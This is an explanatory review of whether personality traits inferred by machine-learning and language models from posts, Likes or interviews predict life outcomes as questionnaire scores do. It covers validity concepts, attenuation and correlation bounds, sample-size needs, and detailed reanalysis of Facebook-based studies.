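# Criterion validity of machine-predicted personality: whether inferred traits predict occupation, brand preference and life decisions

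## What does it mean for a machine-predicted trait to be valid?

A machine-predicted personality trait is a score that a computer model gives a person from something other than a personality questionnaire, such as Facebook posts, spending records, a photograph or an interview transcript. Work on such models goes back to about 2005, and there are now hundreds of studies. Most test how closely the scores agree with the questionnaires they might one day replace. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for how well the scores relate to outcomes outside the model, such as occupation or pay, in the ways the trait should. For example, people whom a model rates as highly conscientious should differ from others in their work, finances or health in roughly the ways that conscientious people do.

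### The Big Five and their questionnaires

Most of the research uses the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to distress, which some questionnaires score in reverse as emotional stability). Psychologists derived these traits from the thousands of words that languages have for describing people, using factor analysis to look for a few dimensions underlying many correlated descriptions. Each trait is a continuous scale with most people near the middle, so "an extravert" is shorthand for someone towards one end.

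Questionnaires measure the traits by having people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves and adding up the answers. Their length varies a great deal. In *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the NEO-PI-R, which has 240 items, 48 for each trait, with some 1,400 older adults in St. Louis. The free IPIP-50, described in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), has ten items per trait, and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory has two.

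Researchers judge machine-predicted trait scores mainly by correlations. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when one measure is no help in predicting the other with a straight line, and 1 when the prediction is exact. Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of .40 explains 16% of the variance. Someone who used a measure that correlated about .40 with a trait to sort people into the upper and lower halves of that trait would get about 63% right, compared with 50% by chance.

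Personality questionnaires are reliable, though not perfectly so. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reports correlations of .67 to .85 between two sittings of the same questionnaire some weeks apart. Two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at .6 to .9 on the same trait. Short questionnaires are noisier, which is often measured with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when all the items for a trait rank people alike. In *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026), alpha was .82 to .89 for a 60-item questionnaire given to 374 people at workplace training sessions. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025), 1,214 Italian Facebook users took a ten-item questionnaire, with two items per trait, and alpha ranged from .32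 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion. This noise lowers any correlation with the questionnaire, so a model tested against such a short one can look worse than it is.

### How a model is built

Nearly every model starts with people who have supplied both their records and their answers to a questionnaire. The best-known collection of such data came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012. Nearly 7.5 million people took at least one of its tests, and about 30% of them agreed to share their profile data (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019, *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*).

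Researchers next turn the records into numbers, called features. For text, these can form a very large table with a row for each person and a column for each word or phrase, most of it zeros. In a 2014 study described by Bleidorn and Hopwood, Park and colleagues began with more than 50,000 words, phrases and topics from the posts of 66,732 Facebook users. They removed the features that barely correlated with the questionnaire traits and condensed the rest to 5,106. A regression then weights the features so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to people's questionnaire scores.

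With thousands of features, some will match the questionnaire scores by chance. Weights fitted to these matches don't help predict anyone else's scores, a problem called overfitting, so the model must be tested on people whose data weren't used to build it. The usual method is cross-validation. Researchers split the sample into five or ten groups, fit the model on all but one, and predict the scores of the group left out. They repeat this until every group has been left out once, then average the results. Hussain and colleagues used five groups and kept each participant in only one. They also set aside a small part of the training data, called a validation set, to decide when to stop fitting, so the test group influenced none of their choices.

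*Personality Research and Assessment in the Era of Machine Learning* (Stachl, Pargent and colleagues, 2020) shows how testing a model on the same data used to build it can inflate its apparent accuracy. The researchers used 1,821 measures of smartphone use to predict extraversion. When they selected the ten measures most correlated with extraversion in the whole sample, then fitted and tested the model on that same sample, it explained 16% of the variance. When they repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation, the figure fell to 4%.

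Those percentages come from a formula that is harder to satisfy than a squared correlation:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's questionnaire score, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average score. R² is 0 if the model predicts the average for everybody, and negative if its predictions are worse than that. A model can have a decent *r* and still have a negative R². When Yang and Li had a language model rate speakers directly, the ratings preserved some of the right order, especially for extraversion, but R² was negative because the ratings were far from the questionnaire scores. This hardly matters for tests against outcomes, because a score that is one point too low for everybody correlates with pay exactly as well as a score without that error.

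Once fitted, the model can score people who never answered a questionnaire, which is its main appeal, but there are then no answers to check its scores against. A model that agrees with questionnaires on one kind of data may agree less on another. Novikov and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers applied a model trained on Facebook text to transcribed speech, and vice versa. Accuracy dropped from .67 to .60 in one case and from .61 to .53 in the other.

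Large language models can rate personality traits without being shown scored examples. Marengo and colleagues gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, only a description of each trait and a year of a person's posts, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. In this "zero-shot" approach, researchers use questionnaires only to check the ratings.

### Self-reports and strangers' impressions

Many models are trained to predict apparent personality, the impression someone makes on strangers, rather than what people report about themselves. The largest such dataset in the 2021 review holds 10,000 video clips, averaging about 15 seconds, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos. Paid online workers compared the clips in pairs and chose which speaker seemed to have more of a trait, such as agreeableness. Strangers tend to agree with one another about someone's personality much more than they agree with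 that person's own view of it.

Models predict strangers' impressions of people far better than they predict people's self-reports. One study in the review used 200 favourite pictures from each of 300 members of the photo site Flickr. Its predictions correlated at .54 to .70 with the traits that strangers attributed to these people, and at .22 to .28 with the people's own answers. Novikov and colleagues argue that this is probably because the strangers and the model had the same material to go on. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) trained models to reproduce direct ratings of written answers and got an average correlation of .83. Such a high correlation suggests that software can replace the reader who rates the answers, but it doesn't show that the reader judged the writer's personality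 correctly.

The choice of target also changes what a link between a predicted trait and an outcome would mean. An employer may reward people for *looking* conscientious, so a model trained to predict strangers' impressions could predict who is rewarded without measuring conscientiousness.

### Four kinds of validity

Bleidorn and Hopwood place machine predictions in a framework that goes back to the psychologist Jane Loevinger's work in the 1950s. It covers a measure's content (whether what goes into it belongs to the trait), its internal structure, including its reliability, and its relations with things outside it. Four kinds of validity concern those outside relations. Suppose a model computes an extraversion score from people's posts.

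Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same trait. An example is the correlation between people's predicted extraversion and their extraversion score on a questionnaire. In Park and colleagues' study, such correlations ranged from .35 for neuroticism to .43 for openness.

Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are as distinct as the traits themselves. A predicted extraversion score, for example, should not correlate with agreeableness much more strongly than extraversion itself does. Park and colleagues' model did less well on this criterion. Its five predicted traits correlated with one another at .29 on average, compared with .19 for the questionnaire traits. One cause is that the same piece of data can help predict several traits. In another study of Facebook users, people who Liked the brand Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low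 in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

A score has criterion validity if it correlates with outcomes that theory links to the trait. For example, people with high extraversion scores might go out more often or be more likely to work in sales. Incremental validity is how much the score improves prediction once other measures are known. If a researcher already has questionnaire results and adding the score doesn't help predict who works in sales, the score has no incremental validity for that outcome, though it may still be cheaper to collect.

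Even a score that predicts well needs other evidence of validity, because prediction alone does not show what the score measures. Bleidorn and Hopwood illustrate this with the history of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire from 1943. Its makers picked items solely because the answers separated patients with different diagnoses. It predicted well, but the scales shared items, and researchers began calling them by number because the names did not describe what they measured. Later versions had to fix these problems. Machine-built scales can have the same problems. In an early study of 167 Facebook users, neuroticism correlated at .18 with the length of a person's surname, which is hard to explain except as chance.

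Machine-learning papers often use "predictive validity" to mean agreement with a questionnaire, which is convergent validity. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, treat the same correlation as a sign of "criterion-related validity", with the questionnaire as the criterion. A claim that a model "predicts personality validly" may therefore not involve any outcome, such as occupation or brand preference.

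It also matters whether the outcome already exists when people produce the text or photograph, or comes later. A nurse's posts mention shifts and wards, so a model might link its scores with nursing simply because the job is in the text. An outcome years ahead cannot leak in so directly, and only a test that uses such an outcome supports a claim to forecast. Much of the evidence comes from easier tests, which use existing outcomes. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven language models score video diaries and recorded streams of thought. They found links with daily behaviour and mental health, including whether people had already received a diagnosis or sought treatment. It is still unknown whether such scores could predict relationships, education or careers better than self-reports, according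 to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, which presents the work.

### The position in 2021

The most comprehensive review of the field is still the one by Novikov and colleagues. From more than 800 candidate papers, they kept 220 that were published in or after 2017 and inferred traits from digital records. Only 44 of these, about a fifth, explicitly described separate training, validation and test phases. The reviewers took such a description as a sign that the researchers had tried to avoid overfitting, but not as proof that they had succeeded.

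The results were hard to compare because the studies reported them in so many ways. Of the 218 studies that built a model, 96 reported an accuracy and only 32 a correlation. To convert the reported figures to correlations, the reviewers simulated data with known correlations and calculated the accuracy and other measures that each would produce. Sixteen of the 44 studies reported only average errors, which could not be converted. After a few more exclusions, 24 studies remained, some of them on intelligence or values instead of the Big Five.

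On this evidence, the credible upper limit for the correlation between predicted traits and self-reports was .42 to .48, depending on the trait, or roughly 18% to 23% of the variance. A few studies reported higher correlations, including one of about .75 for neuroticism, but that study used a dataset of 58 people, and it was unclear whether the researchers had prepared the features on the training data alone.

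A correlation of .48 is below the .6 to .9 between two questionnaires, and Novikov and colleagues concluded that one cannot readily treat the predictions as estimates of the original traits or count on them to reproduce the traits' known links with life outcomes. It compares better with the accuracy of human judges. *Digital data and personality*, a meta-analysis covering 24,124 people, found that judges' agreement with self-reports ranged from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness. Language models have not clearly done better since. In 2025 and 2026, Marengo and colleagues reached .18 to .31 and Yang and Li averaged .26, while Wright and colleagues matched or exceeded the usual benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on interviews and got .72 for conscientiousness but slightly less than zero for openness, testing it on a single held-out fifth of 518 people.

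Tests against outcomes were rare. The review found one study that approached discriminant validity, none on incremental validity, and one that examined reliability and criterion validity in the conventional way. This last study predicted traits from recordings of brain activity, and the predicted traits correlated with other questionnaire measures, though less strongly than the questionnaire traits did. The reviewers dropped it from their comparison of agreement because it used the entire dataset, including the test cases, to prepare the data. A handful of other papers compared predicted traits between occupations or between the followers of two car brands. These papers seldom made clear which differences to expect from theory, and Novikov and colleagues thought a common bias might explain the links just as well as personality does.

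## How strong a link with an outcome should be expected?

If a predicted trait correlates at .08 with pay, the model may have failed, or it may have done as well as could be expected. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how strongly the trait correlates with pay when measured by questionnaire, and how much weaker that correlation should be when the prediction agrees only partly with the questionnaire.

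### What questionnaires achieve

In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), Christopher Soto repeated 78 published tests of a link between a Big Five trait and a life outcome, typically with about 1,500 people, and registered the analyses in advance. In 87% of the attempts, the result was statistically significant and in the expected direction. The effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals, so someone who finds a correlation of .20 in an older paper should expect about .15.

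Soto (2021), in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, used the project's same 6,126 American adults to test a longer list of 83 outcomes, including salary, volunteering, drug use and religiousness. Of the 415 possible links between the five traits and these outcomes, 293 reached at least .10 among men, women or both, and only 33 of those differed meaningfully between men and women. Many links weakened considerably when Soto held the other four traits constant, because the traits overlap. Agreeable people, for example, also tend to be conscientious. A benchmark for a predicted trait should therefore control for the other traits if the test does, and leave them uncontrolled if it doesn't.

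In the same data, Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, examined the 53 outcomes with answers from at least 3,000 people. Ignoring sign, the correlation between one trait and one outcome averaged .20, with a median of .17. They also fitted models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this for 100 random splits. On average, the five traits together explained 16.6% of the variance in an outcome, equivalent to a correlation of about .41. The questionnaire's 15 facets, which are narrower traits such as sociability and anxiety, explained 18.0%, and its 60 individual items explained 20.9%. Facets and items explained more than 45% of the variance in forgiveness and existential well-being, but less than 3% in heart disease and substance abuse.

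Forgiveness and well-being are close to personality traits, and the participants reported on both their traits and their outcomes. People who tend to describe themselves favourably will do so in both reports, which creates a correlation even if the trait has nothing to do with the outcome. To estimate the size of this effect, Stewart and colleagues removed from each personality item the variance it shared with the sum of all the others. The average correlation fell from .20 to .11. The five traits together still explained 16.5% of the variance, so this answering habit does not account for their combined predictive power. Soto's replications also gave larger effects where the original study had used self-reported outcomes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*.

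*The Power of Personality*, a 2007 review by Roberts and colleagues, covered mortality, divorce and occupational attainment, which don't depend on how people describe themselves. It included only studies that measured personality first and then followed people, and it favoured those that controlled for people's backgrounds. It found that the effects of personality traits were indistinguishable in size from those of socioeconomic status and cognitive ability.

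*Relationship between Personality and Mortality among Japanese Older Adults* (2022) covers 1,227 people, 502 of whom died within 14.5 years. The most conscientious third died at about two-thirds the rate of the least conscientious third. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* (2025) uses Swedish registers and personality ratings from military conscription, which are not Big Five scores. Married men with the lowest rating on one of the two scales had a risk of divorce more than 80% higher than the reference group, or 58% higher after the researchers adjusted for income and education. Comparisons between extreme groups like these make the links look stronger than the underlying correlations do.

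Links with income and wealth are weaker. In *Who Does Well in Life?*, single traits correlated with them at .04 to .20, ignoring sign, whereas cognitive ability correlated at .34 with income and .40 with wealth. Conscientiousness correlated with income at .08. The traits correlated more strongly with life satisfaction, at .17 to .36.

### What imperfect agreement costs

These are the correlations for questionnaires. A predicted trait contains additional error, and Le, Schmidt and Putka (2009) observe that many researchers in the social sciences still overlook or misunderstand what measurement error does to their results. The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Let T be the questionnaire trait, P the predicted trait and Y the outcome, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *a* be the correlation between P and T, and *b* the correlation between T and Y. A regression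 splits P into a part that follows T and a remainder E, which is uncorrelated with T:

P = aT + √(1 − a²) E

Multiplying both sides by Y and averaging over people gives the correlation between the predicted trait and the outcome:

r(P, Y) = ab + √(1 − a²) · r(E, Y)

E is the model's error, meaning the part of the predicted score that the questionnaire score doesn't account for. If E is unrelated to the outcome, the last term is zero and the expected correlation weakens to the product *ab*, an effect called attenuation.

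If a model's predictions correlate .40 with questionnaire scores, which is typical of the better models, and the questionnaire trait correlates .20 with an outcome, the expected correlation between the predicted trait and the outcome is the product, .08. The share of the outcome's variance explained drops from 4% with the questionnaire to about 0.6% with the prediction.

Such a small correlation takes a large sample to detect. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people who give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* is approximately

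n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This comes to about 195 people for a correlation of .20 and about 1,220 for .08. The same approximation reproduces Soto's calculation that 1,500 people give a 97.3% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. With 200 people, a researcher would detect a true correlation of .08 only about one time in five. With the 374 people in Yang and Li's study, the chance would be about one in three. Null results from samples of these sizes are therefore weak evidence against a model. With 200 people, a correlation must be about .14 or more to be significant, so a study that detects a true correlation of .08 will overstate it by at least three-quarters.

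Many realistic cases need larger samples. If the questionnaire correlation is .11, the average that Stewart and colleagues found after removing the general answering habit, the expected correlation for the machine-inferred trait is .044, and the test needs about 4,050 people. For conscientiousness and income, a questionnaire correlation of .08 becomes .032, and the test needs about 7,700 people.

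### When the error is related to the outcome

These calculations assume that the error E is unrelated to the outcome. At an agreement of .40, the formula for the predicted trait gives T a weight of .40 and E a weight of .92. E, which is unrelated to the questionnaire score, therefore accounts for 84% of the variance in the predicted score, so even a slight correlation between E and the outcome changes the result. If that correlation is just .13, the predicted trait's correlation with the outcome rises from .08 to .20, the same as the questionnaire's. If it is −.09, the predicted trait's correlation with the outcome falls to about zero.

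The largest possible change follows from splitting the outcome in the same way, into a part that follows T and a remainder F. The correlation between the predicted trait and the outcome is then *ab* plus √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) times the correlation between E and F. Since that last correlation must lie between −1 and 1,

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r(P, Y) ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

*When is correlation transitive?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives this proof and shows that both limits are attainable. With an agreement of .40 and a correlation of .20 between the questionnaire and the outcome, the limits are .08 ± .90, or −.82 and .98. Agreement of .40 is therefore compatible with almost any correlation between the predicted trait and the outcome, including a strong one in the wrong direction.

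The reason is easier to see if the variables are treated as arrows, with the correlation between any two equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of .40 corresponds to 66 degrees and one of .20 to 78 degrees. The predicted trait is therefore 66 degrees from the questionnaire trait, and the outcome is 78 degrees from it, but these two angles don't determine the angle between the predicted trait and the outcome. If both lie in the same direction from the questionnaire trait, they are only 12 degrees apart and correlate at .98. If they lie in opposite directions from it, they are 145 degrees apart and correlate at −.82. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, uses the same geometry to show that the product of the two known correlations is a good approximation of the third when both angles are small, but 66 and 78 degrees are far from small.

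If a predicted trait correlates positively with a questionnaire score (a), and that score correlates positively with an outcome (b), the predicted trait is guaranteed to correlate positively with the outcome only when a² + b² exceeds 1. When b is .20, a would have to be more than .98, which is higher than the correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire.

The product of the two known correlations is still a sensible starting point. The essay proves that it is the average result when the three variables are, in effect, arrows pointing in random directions that satisfy those correlations. In the comments, one reader recommends thinking about what causes the correlations, and a reply agrees that the product is useful only when nothing else is known about the variables. Researchers who use posts or photographs generally know more, for instance that a person's age shows in them.

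For a questionnaire trait that correlates at .20 with the outcome, the table gives the predicted trait's expected correlation with that outcome, the sample needed to detect it and the range of possible correlations. The last column gives the largest possible difference between the questionnaire's and the prediction's correlations with any outcome.

| Agreement with questionnaire | Expected correlation | People needed for 80% power | Possible range | Largest gap for any outcome |
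|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .06 | 2,180 | −.87 to .99 | 1.18 |
| .40 | .08 | 1,220 | −.82 to .98 | 1.10 |
| .50 | .10 | 780 | −.75 to .95 | 1.00 |
| .70 | .14 | 400 | −.56 to .84 | .77 |
| .90 | .18 | 240 | −.25 to .61 | .45 |
| .95 | .19 | 220 | −.12 to .50 | .32 |

### How far proxies stray in practice

Carlson and Herdman (2012), in *Understanding the impact of convergent validity on research results*, treated the problem as one of proxies. Researchers often have to replace the measure they want with a correlated one, and they hope that the results would have been much the same.

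If two measures, T and P, correlate at *r*, their correlations with an outcome can differ by at most √(2(1 − r)). With all variables standardised, this difference equals the covariance of the outcome with T − P, which has a variance of 2(1 − r). A standardised outcome's covariance with any variable cannot exceed that variable's standard deviation. For measures that correlate at .95, the limit is .32, slightly above the gap of .29 that Novikov and colleagues quote from Carlson and Herdman. The gap reaches the limit only if the outcome depends entirely on the difference between the two measures, in which case, at *r* = .95, it correlates at .16 with one and −.16 with the other.

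Novikov and colleagues simulated some of these extreme cases for a trait and a proxy that correlate at .50, and in each one the outcome depended on the difference between the two. They point out that random error cannot produce this dependence. The difference has to reflect a real characteristic that varies between people and is closely related to the outcome. Large gaps should therefore be uncommon, but they are most likely where a model makes systematic errors that are related to the outcome.

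Carlson and Herdman also collected correlations from published research to see how large the gaps are in practice. The gap was below .1 in 45% of the cases where trait and proxy correlated at .30. Novikov and colleagues reasonably consider this less grim than the theory, but a gap of .1 is half of a typical link of .20. Small gaps are also more likely when the trait itself is only weakly linked to the outcome. If trait and proxy correlate at .30, attenuation alone keeps the gap below .1 for any outcome that correlates with the trait at less than .14. Even a proxy that correlates with nothing would show a gap below .1 for any outcome that correlates with the trait at less than .1.

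Carlson and Herdman advised against using proxies that correlate below .50 with the measure they replace. The credible upper limits in the 2021 review, .42 to .48, are below this cutoff for every Big Five trait. The cutoff is a rule of thumb based on what tends to happen rather than a mathematical threshold, since at .50 the proxy's correlation with the outcome could still be anywhere from −.75 to .95. Still, most current models agree too weakly with questionnaires for that agreement to replace a direct test against the outcome.

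### Correlations above the attenuated value

Suppose a study finds a correlation of .16 between a predicted trait and an outcome, but multiplying the predicted trait's correlation with a questionnaire by the questionnaire's correlation with the outcome gives .08. The predicted trait may be a better measure than its agreement with the noisy questionnaire suggests. The noise lowers both correlations in the product, but the predicted score doesn't contain it.

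The correction is simple if the questionnaire and the prediction both reflect the same underlying trait and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. Let *s* be the share of the questionnaire's variance that reflects the trait. The two correlations, *a* and *b*, are then each √*s* times what they would be with a perfect questionnaire, so the expected correlation between prediction and outcome is *ab*/*s*. The reliabilities of Soto's 60-item questionnaire were .79 to .89. With *s* at .80, the expected correlation rises from .08 to .10. If *s* were .50 for a very short questionnaire, the expected correlation would rise to .16, and the result would no longer be surprising.

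Answering habits also affect the expected correlation. Stewart and colleagues cite psychologist Robert McCrae's estimate that more than a third of the variance in personality scales reflects the rater's own answering habits. This would make *s* lower than the reliability, and so raise the expected correlation. However, if people also report the outcome themselves, the same habits inflate the questionnaire's correlation with it. A score computed from spending records may not share those habits, so its correlation with the outcome could fall below the simple product.

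A model can also do better than expected because it captures the part of a trait that matters for a particular outcome. Stewart and colleagues describe research in which neuroticism's link with body mass index came from two items about eating. As a simplified example, a trait might have two equal and unrelated halves, only one of which is related to the outcome. If a questionnaire measuring the whole trait correlates at .20 with the outcome, a model that perfectly captures only the relevant half would correlate at .71 with the questionnaire and .28 with the outcome. A model that perfectly captures only the irrelevant half would also correlate at .71 with the questionnaire, but at zero with the outcome. Both models would therefore do equally well on a test of convergent validity.

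The error in a predicted trait score may also be related to the outcome, because the score partly reflects something other than the trait, such as a person's age or job. This can raise the correlation as much as a more accurate measure of personality would.

The size of the correlation sometimes helps to separate these explanations. If the questionnaire correlates at .20 with an outcome and 80% of its variance reflects the trait, a perfect measure of the whole trait would correlate at .20/√.80, or .22. If a predicted trait correlates at .35, some of that correlation must come from one part of the trait or from something else entirely. Below .22, the correlation alone isn't enough to separate the explanations. A test of incremental validity over the questionnaire isn't enough either, because a contaminated score can improve the prediction just as a more accurate one can. Researchers have to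 find out what the extra part of the score contains, for example by checking whether the link persists among people of the same age and occupation.

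## Do predicted traits relate to outcomes as questionnaire traits do?

The most direct test is to score the same people by questionnaire and by model, then compare how the two sets of scores correlate with the same outcomes. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*. They tested their Facebook model on 4,824 users who were not in its training data and had each written at least 1,000 words. The users' median age was 20.

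The researchers had data on 14 outcomes, each for between 549 and 1,842 of the test users. Seven came from further questionnaires: life satisfaction, impulsiveness, fair-mindedness, self-disclosure, self-monitoring (how far people adjust their behaviour to an audience), recent visits to a physician and recent days of sickness. The number of friends and, for users who had filled in the field, political views came from Facebook profiles. The last five were Facebook friends' ratings of the user's Big Five traits, with two items per trait.

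Five traits and 14 outcomes make 70 pairs of correlations, each with one from the questionnaire and one from the language model. The two correlations had the same sign in 60 pairs, and most of the exceptions involved correlations close to zero. The questionnaire's correlation was usually stronger, significantly so in 21 pairs. The difference varied by trait. Ignoring sign, the correlations for neuroticism averaged .19 by questionnaire and .10 by language, while those for agreeableness averaged .13 and .12.

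The table shows ten of the pairs. The last column is the attenuated value, which is the questionnaire's correlation multiplied by the model's agreement with the questionnaire for that trait.

| Trait and outcome | Questionnaire | Language model | Attenuated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, life satisfaction | −.46 | −.19 | −.16 |
| Extraversion, life satisfaction | .24 | .13 | .10 |
| Agreeableness, life satisfaction | .24 | .21 | .08 |
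| Conscientiousness, impulsiveness | −.43 | −.10 | −.16 |
| Neuroticism, days of sickness | .22 | .11 | .08 |
| Openness, liberal politics | .32 | .22 | .14 |
| Extraversion, number of Facebook friends | .18 | .23 | .08 |
| Extraversion, friend's rating of extraversion | .39 | .24 | .16 |
| Agreeableness, liberal politics | −.01 | −.19 | .00 |
| Conscientiousness, physician visits | −.05 | .12 | −.02 |

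### Why the links are stronger than expected

The language model's correlations with outcomes are weaker than the questionnaire's, but most are stronger than expected from its modest agreement with the questionnaire. In 21 of the 70 trait-outcome pairs, the questionnaire trait correlated with the outcome at .20 or more. The language model's correlation was above the value expected from that agreement in 17 of these pairs, equal to it to two decimal places in two, and below it in two, both involving impulsiveness.

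Noise in the questionnaires explains some of this, since about half of the test users answered a version with only 20 items, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For agreeableness, the four strongest questionnaire links averaged .30, and the language model's average for the same four was about three-quarters of that. Given an agreement of .35 between the model and the questionnaire, noise alone could produce this result only if less than half of the variance in agreeableness questionnaire scores reflected the trait.

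The model's scores also contain something stable that the questionnaire does not measure. Park and colleagues scored the same people's posts from successive six-month periods, and the scores correlated at .70 on average. If the predicted scores were just the questionnaire trait plus fresh random noise in each period, they would correlate at only about .14, the square of their average correlation with the questionnaire (.38). More than half of the variance in the predicted scores is therefore stable but not shared with the questionnaire. Some of it may be personality that the questionnaire missed. The rest could be anything lasting that affects how people write, such as their age, education or social circle.

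The last two rows of the table suggest that the predicted scores partly reflect something other than the intended trait. Predicted agreeableness correlated with conservatism, but questionnaire agreeableness did not. Predicted conscientiousness correlated with more visits to a physician, while questionnaire conscientiousness had a slight negative correlation that could easily be zero. In both cases the two correlations differ by about four standard errors, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance even among 70 comparisons.

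Swearing may partly explain the political link. Park and colleagues found that words such as "damn" and "bullshit" lowered both predicted agreeableness and predicted conscientiousness, while words such as "great" and "wonderful" raised both. Partly for this reason, the two predicted traits correlated at .44, compared with .17 for the questionnaire traits. If liberal users swear more, their predicted agreeableness will be lower even if they treat people just as well. The result for physician visits could reflect age or sex, which the researchers did not hold constant in this comparison.

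### Comparing whole patterns

Park and colleagues also summarised the seventy pairs of correlations with a column-vector correlation for each trait. For extraversion, one column lists the questionnaire trait's correlations with the 14 outcomes and a second lists the predicted trait's. The researchers applied a transformation that stretches large correlations slightly, then correlated the two columns. A high value means that the outcomes most strongly related to the questionnaire trait are also the ones most strongly related to the predicted trait. The idea comes from the nomological network, the set of relations that theory predicts between a trait and other variables. Two measures of the same trait should have similar networks.

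The column-vector correlations were .83 for openness and extraversion, .86 for conscientiousness, .90 for agreeableness and .96 for neuroticism. These are much higher than the average agreement of .38 between the scores themselves, but the two statistics measure different things. An invented example with four outcomes shows what a column-vector correlation leaves out.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Model A | Model B |
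|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | .20 | .04 | .14 |
| Volunteering | .10 | .02 | .12 |
| Exercise | .00 | .00 | .10 |
| Smoking | −.10 | −.02 | .08 |

Both models have a column-vector correlation of 1.00 with the questionnaire. Model A's correlations are all a fifth of the questionnaire's, and the largest explains less than 0.2% of the variance in its outcome, so the model would be useless for most purposes. Model B has larger correlations, but it links the trait with more smoking instead of less. The column-vector correlation ignores the columns' scale and average level, so it does not reveal either fault.

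The choice of outcomes also matters. A friend's rating of someone's extraversion is another measure of extraversion, so a model that agrees with questionnaires can be expected to agree somewhat with friends too. Recalculating the column-vector correlations from the published figures without the five friends' ratings leaves four of them almost unchanged, at between .85 and .96, but the one for extraversion falls from .83 to about .56. With nine outcomes, this figure is imprecise, and it partly reflects the direction in which the outcomes are scored. The cosine between the two columns, which does not depend on scoring direction, is .87.

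A more serious problem is that these outcomes barely separate some of the traits. Across the same nine outcomes, the column for predicted conscientiousness correlates at .86 with the column for questionnaire conscientiousness, but at .91 with the column for questionnaire agreeableness. This is partly because the two questionnaire columns correlate at .95 with each other. People high in either trait describe themselves as more satisfied, fair-minded and open about themselves, and as less impulsive. If the researchers had accidentally swapped the two predicted scores, the correlations between columns would hardly have revealed it. A convincing test needs outcomes that the traits should relate to differently, and researchers have to choose those outcomes before they see the results.

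### Do self-reported outcomes favour questionnaires?

Park and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to the language model. Half of the outcomes came from other questionnaires, so people's habits in answering questionnaires can inflate the personality questionnaire's correlations with those outcomes. The model has no access to the answers, so these habits inflate its correlations much less. The researchers could not tell how much of the questionnaires' advantage came from these habits and how much from measuring the traits better.

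Their own figures allow a rough check. Fifteen of the 21 stronger links involve outcomes measured by other questionnaires. For these, the personality questionnaire's correlations averaged .31 and the language model's .17, or 55% as much. For the five links between a trait and a friend's rating of that trait, the averages were .32 and .24, or 75% as much. The language model's correlations are closer to the questionnaire's when someone else supplies the outcome, as we would expect if the objection is right.

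Still, the questionnaires matched friends' ratings more closely than the machine predictions did for every trait except openness, so shared answering habits can't be the only reason for the questionnaires' advantage. The friends' ratings may also have favoured the questionnaires slightly, because friends answered items from the same personality questionnaire. Some friends might also have seen the users' scores before rating them, since the Facebook application let users share their results.

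Predicted extraversion was more strongly related than questionnaire extraversion to the number of Facebook friends (.23 compared with .18), an outcome that doesn't depend on self-description. But people with a large audience may write on Facebook in ways that look more extraverted, so this outcome may favour a model trained on Facebook posts. Employment records, medical records or observed behaviour would allow a fairer comparison, because they come from neither the questionnaire nor Facebook.

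### Predictions from Facebook Likes

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared 86,220 volunteers' self-ratings on a 100-item personality questionnaire with a model's predictions from Facebook Likes and with ratings by Facebook friends. The model's predictions correlated with the self-ratings at .56, and the friends' ratings correlated with them at .49.

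They then used each judge's scores to predict 13 outcomes, including life satisfaction, depression, political attitudes, physical health and substance use. The model predicted every outcome except life satisfaction better than the friends did. It also did better than people's self-ratings at predicting substance use, field of study, network size and Facebook activity. Most of the 13 outcomes were self-reported, which gave the self-ratings an advantage because the same answering habits affected both measures.

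These results are less informative about single traits than Park and colleagues' results, because Youyou and colleagues entered all five traits together in a regression for each outcome. Such a regression shows how much useful information the five scores contain between them, but not whether substance use, for example, relates to predicted conscientiousness as it does to conscientiousness itself. If all five predicted scores partly reflect age, the regression can combine them into a fair estimate of a person's age and use that to predict the outcome.

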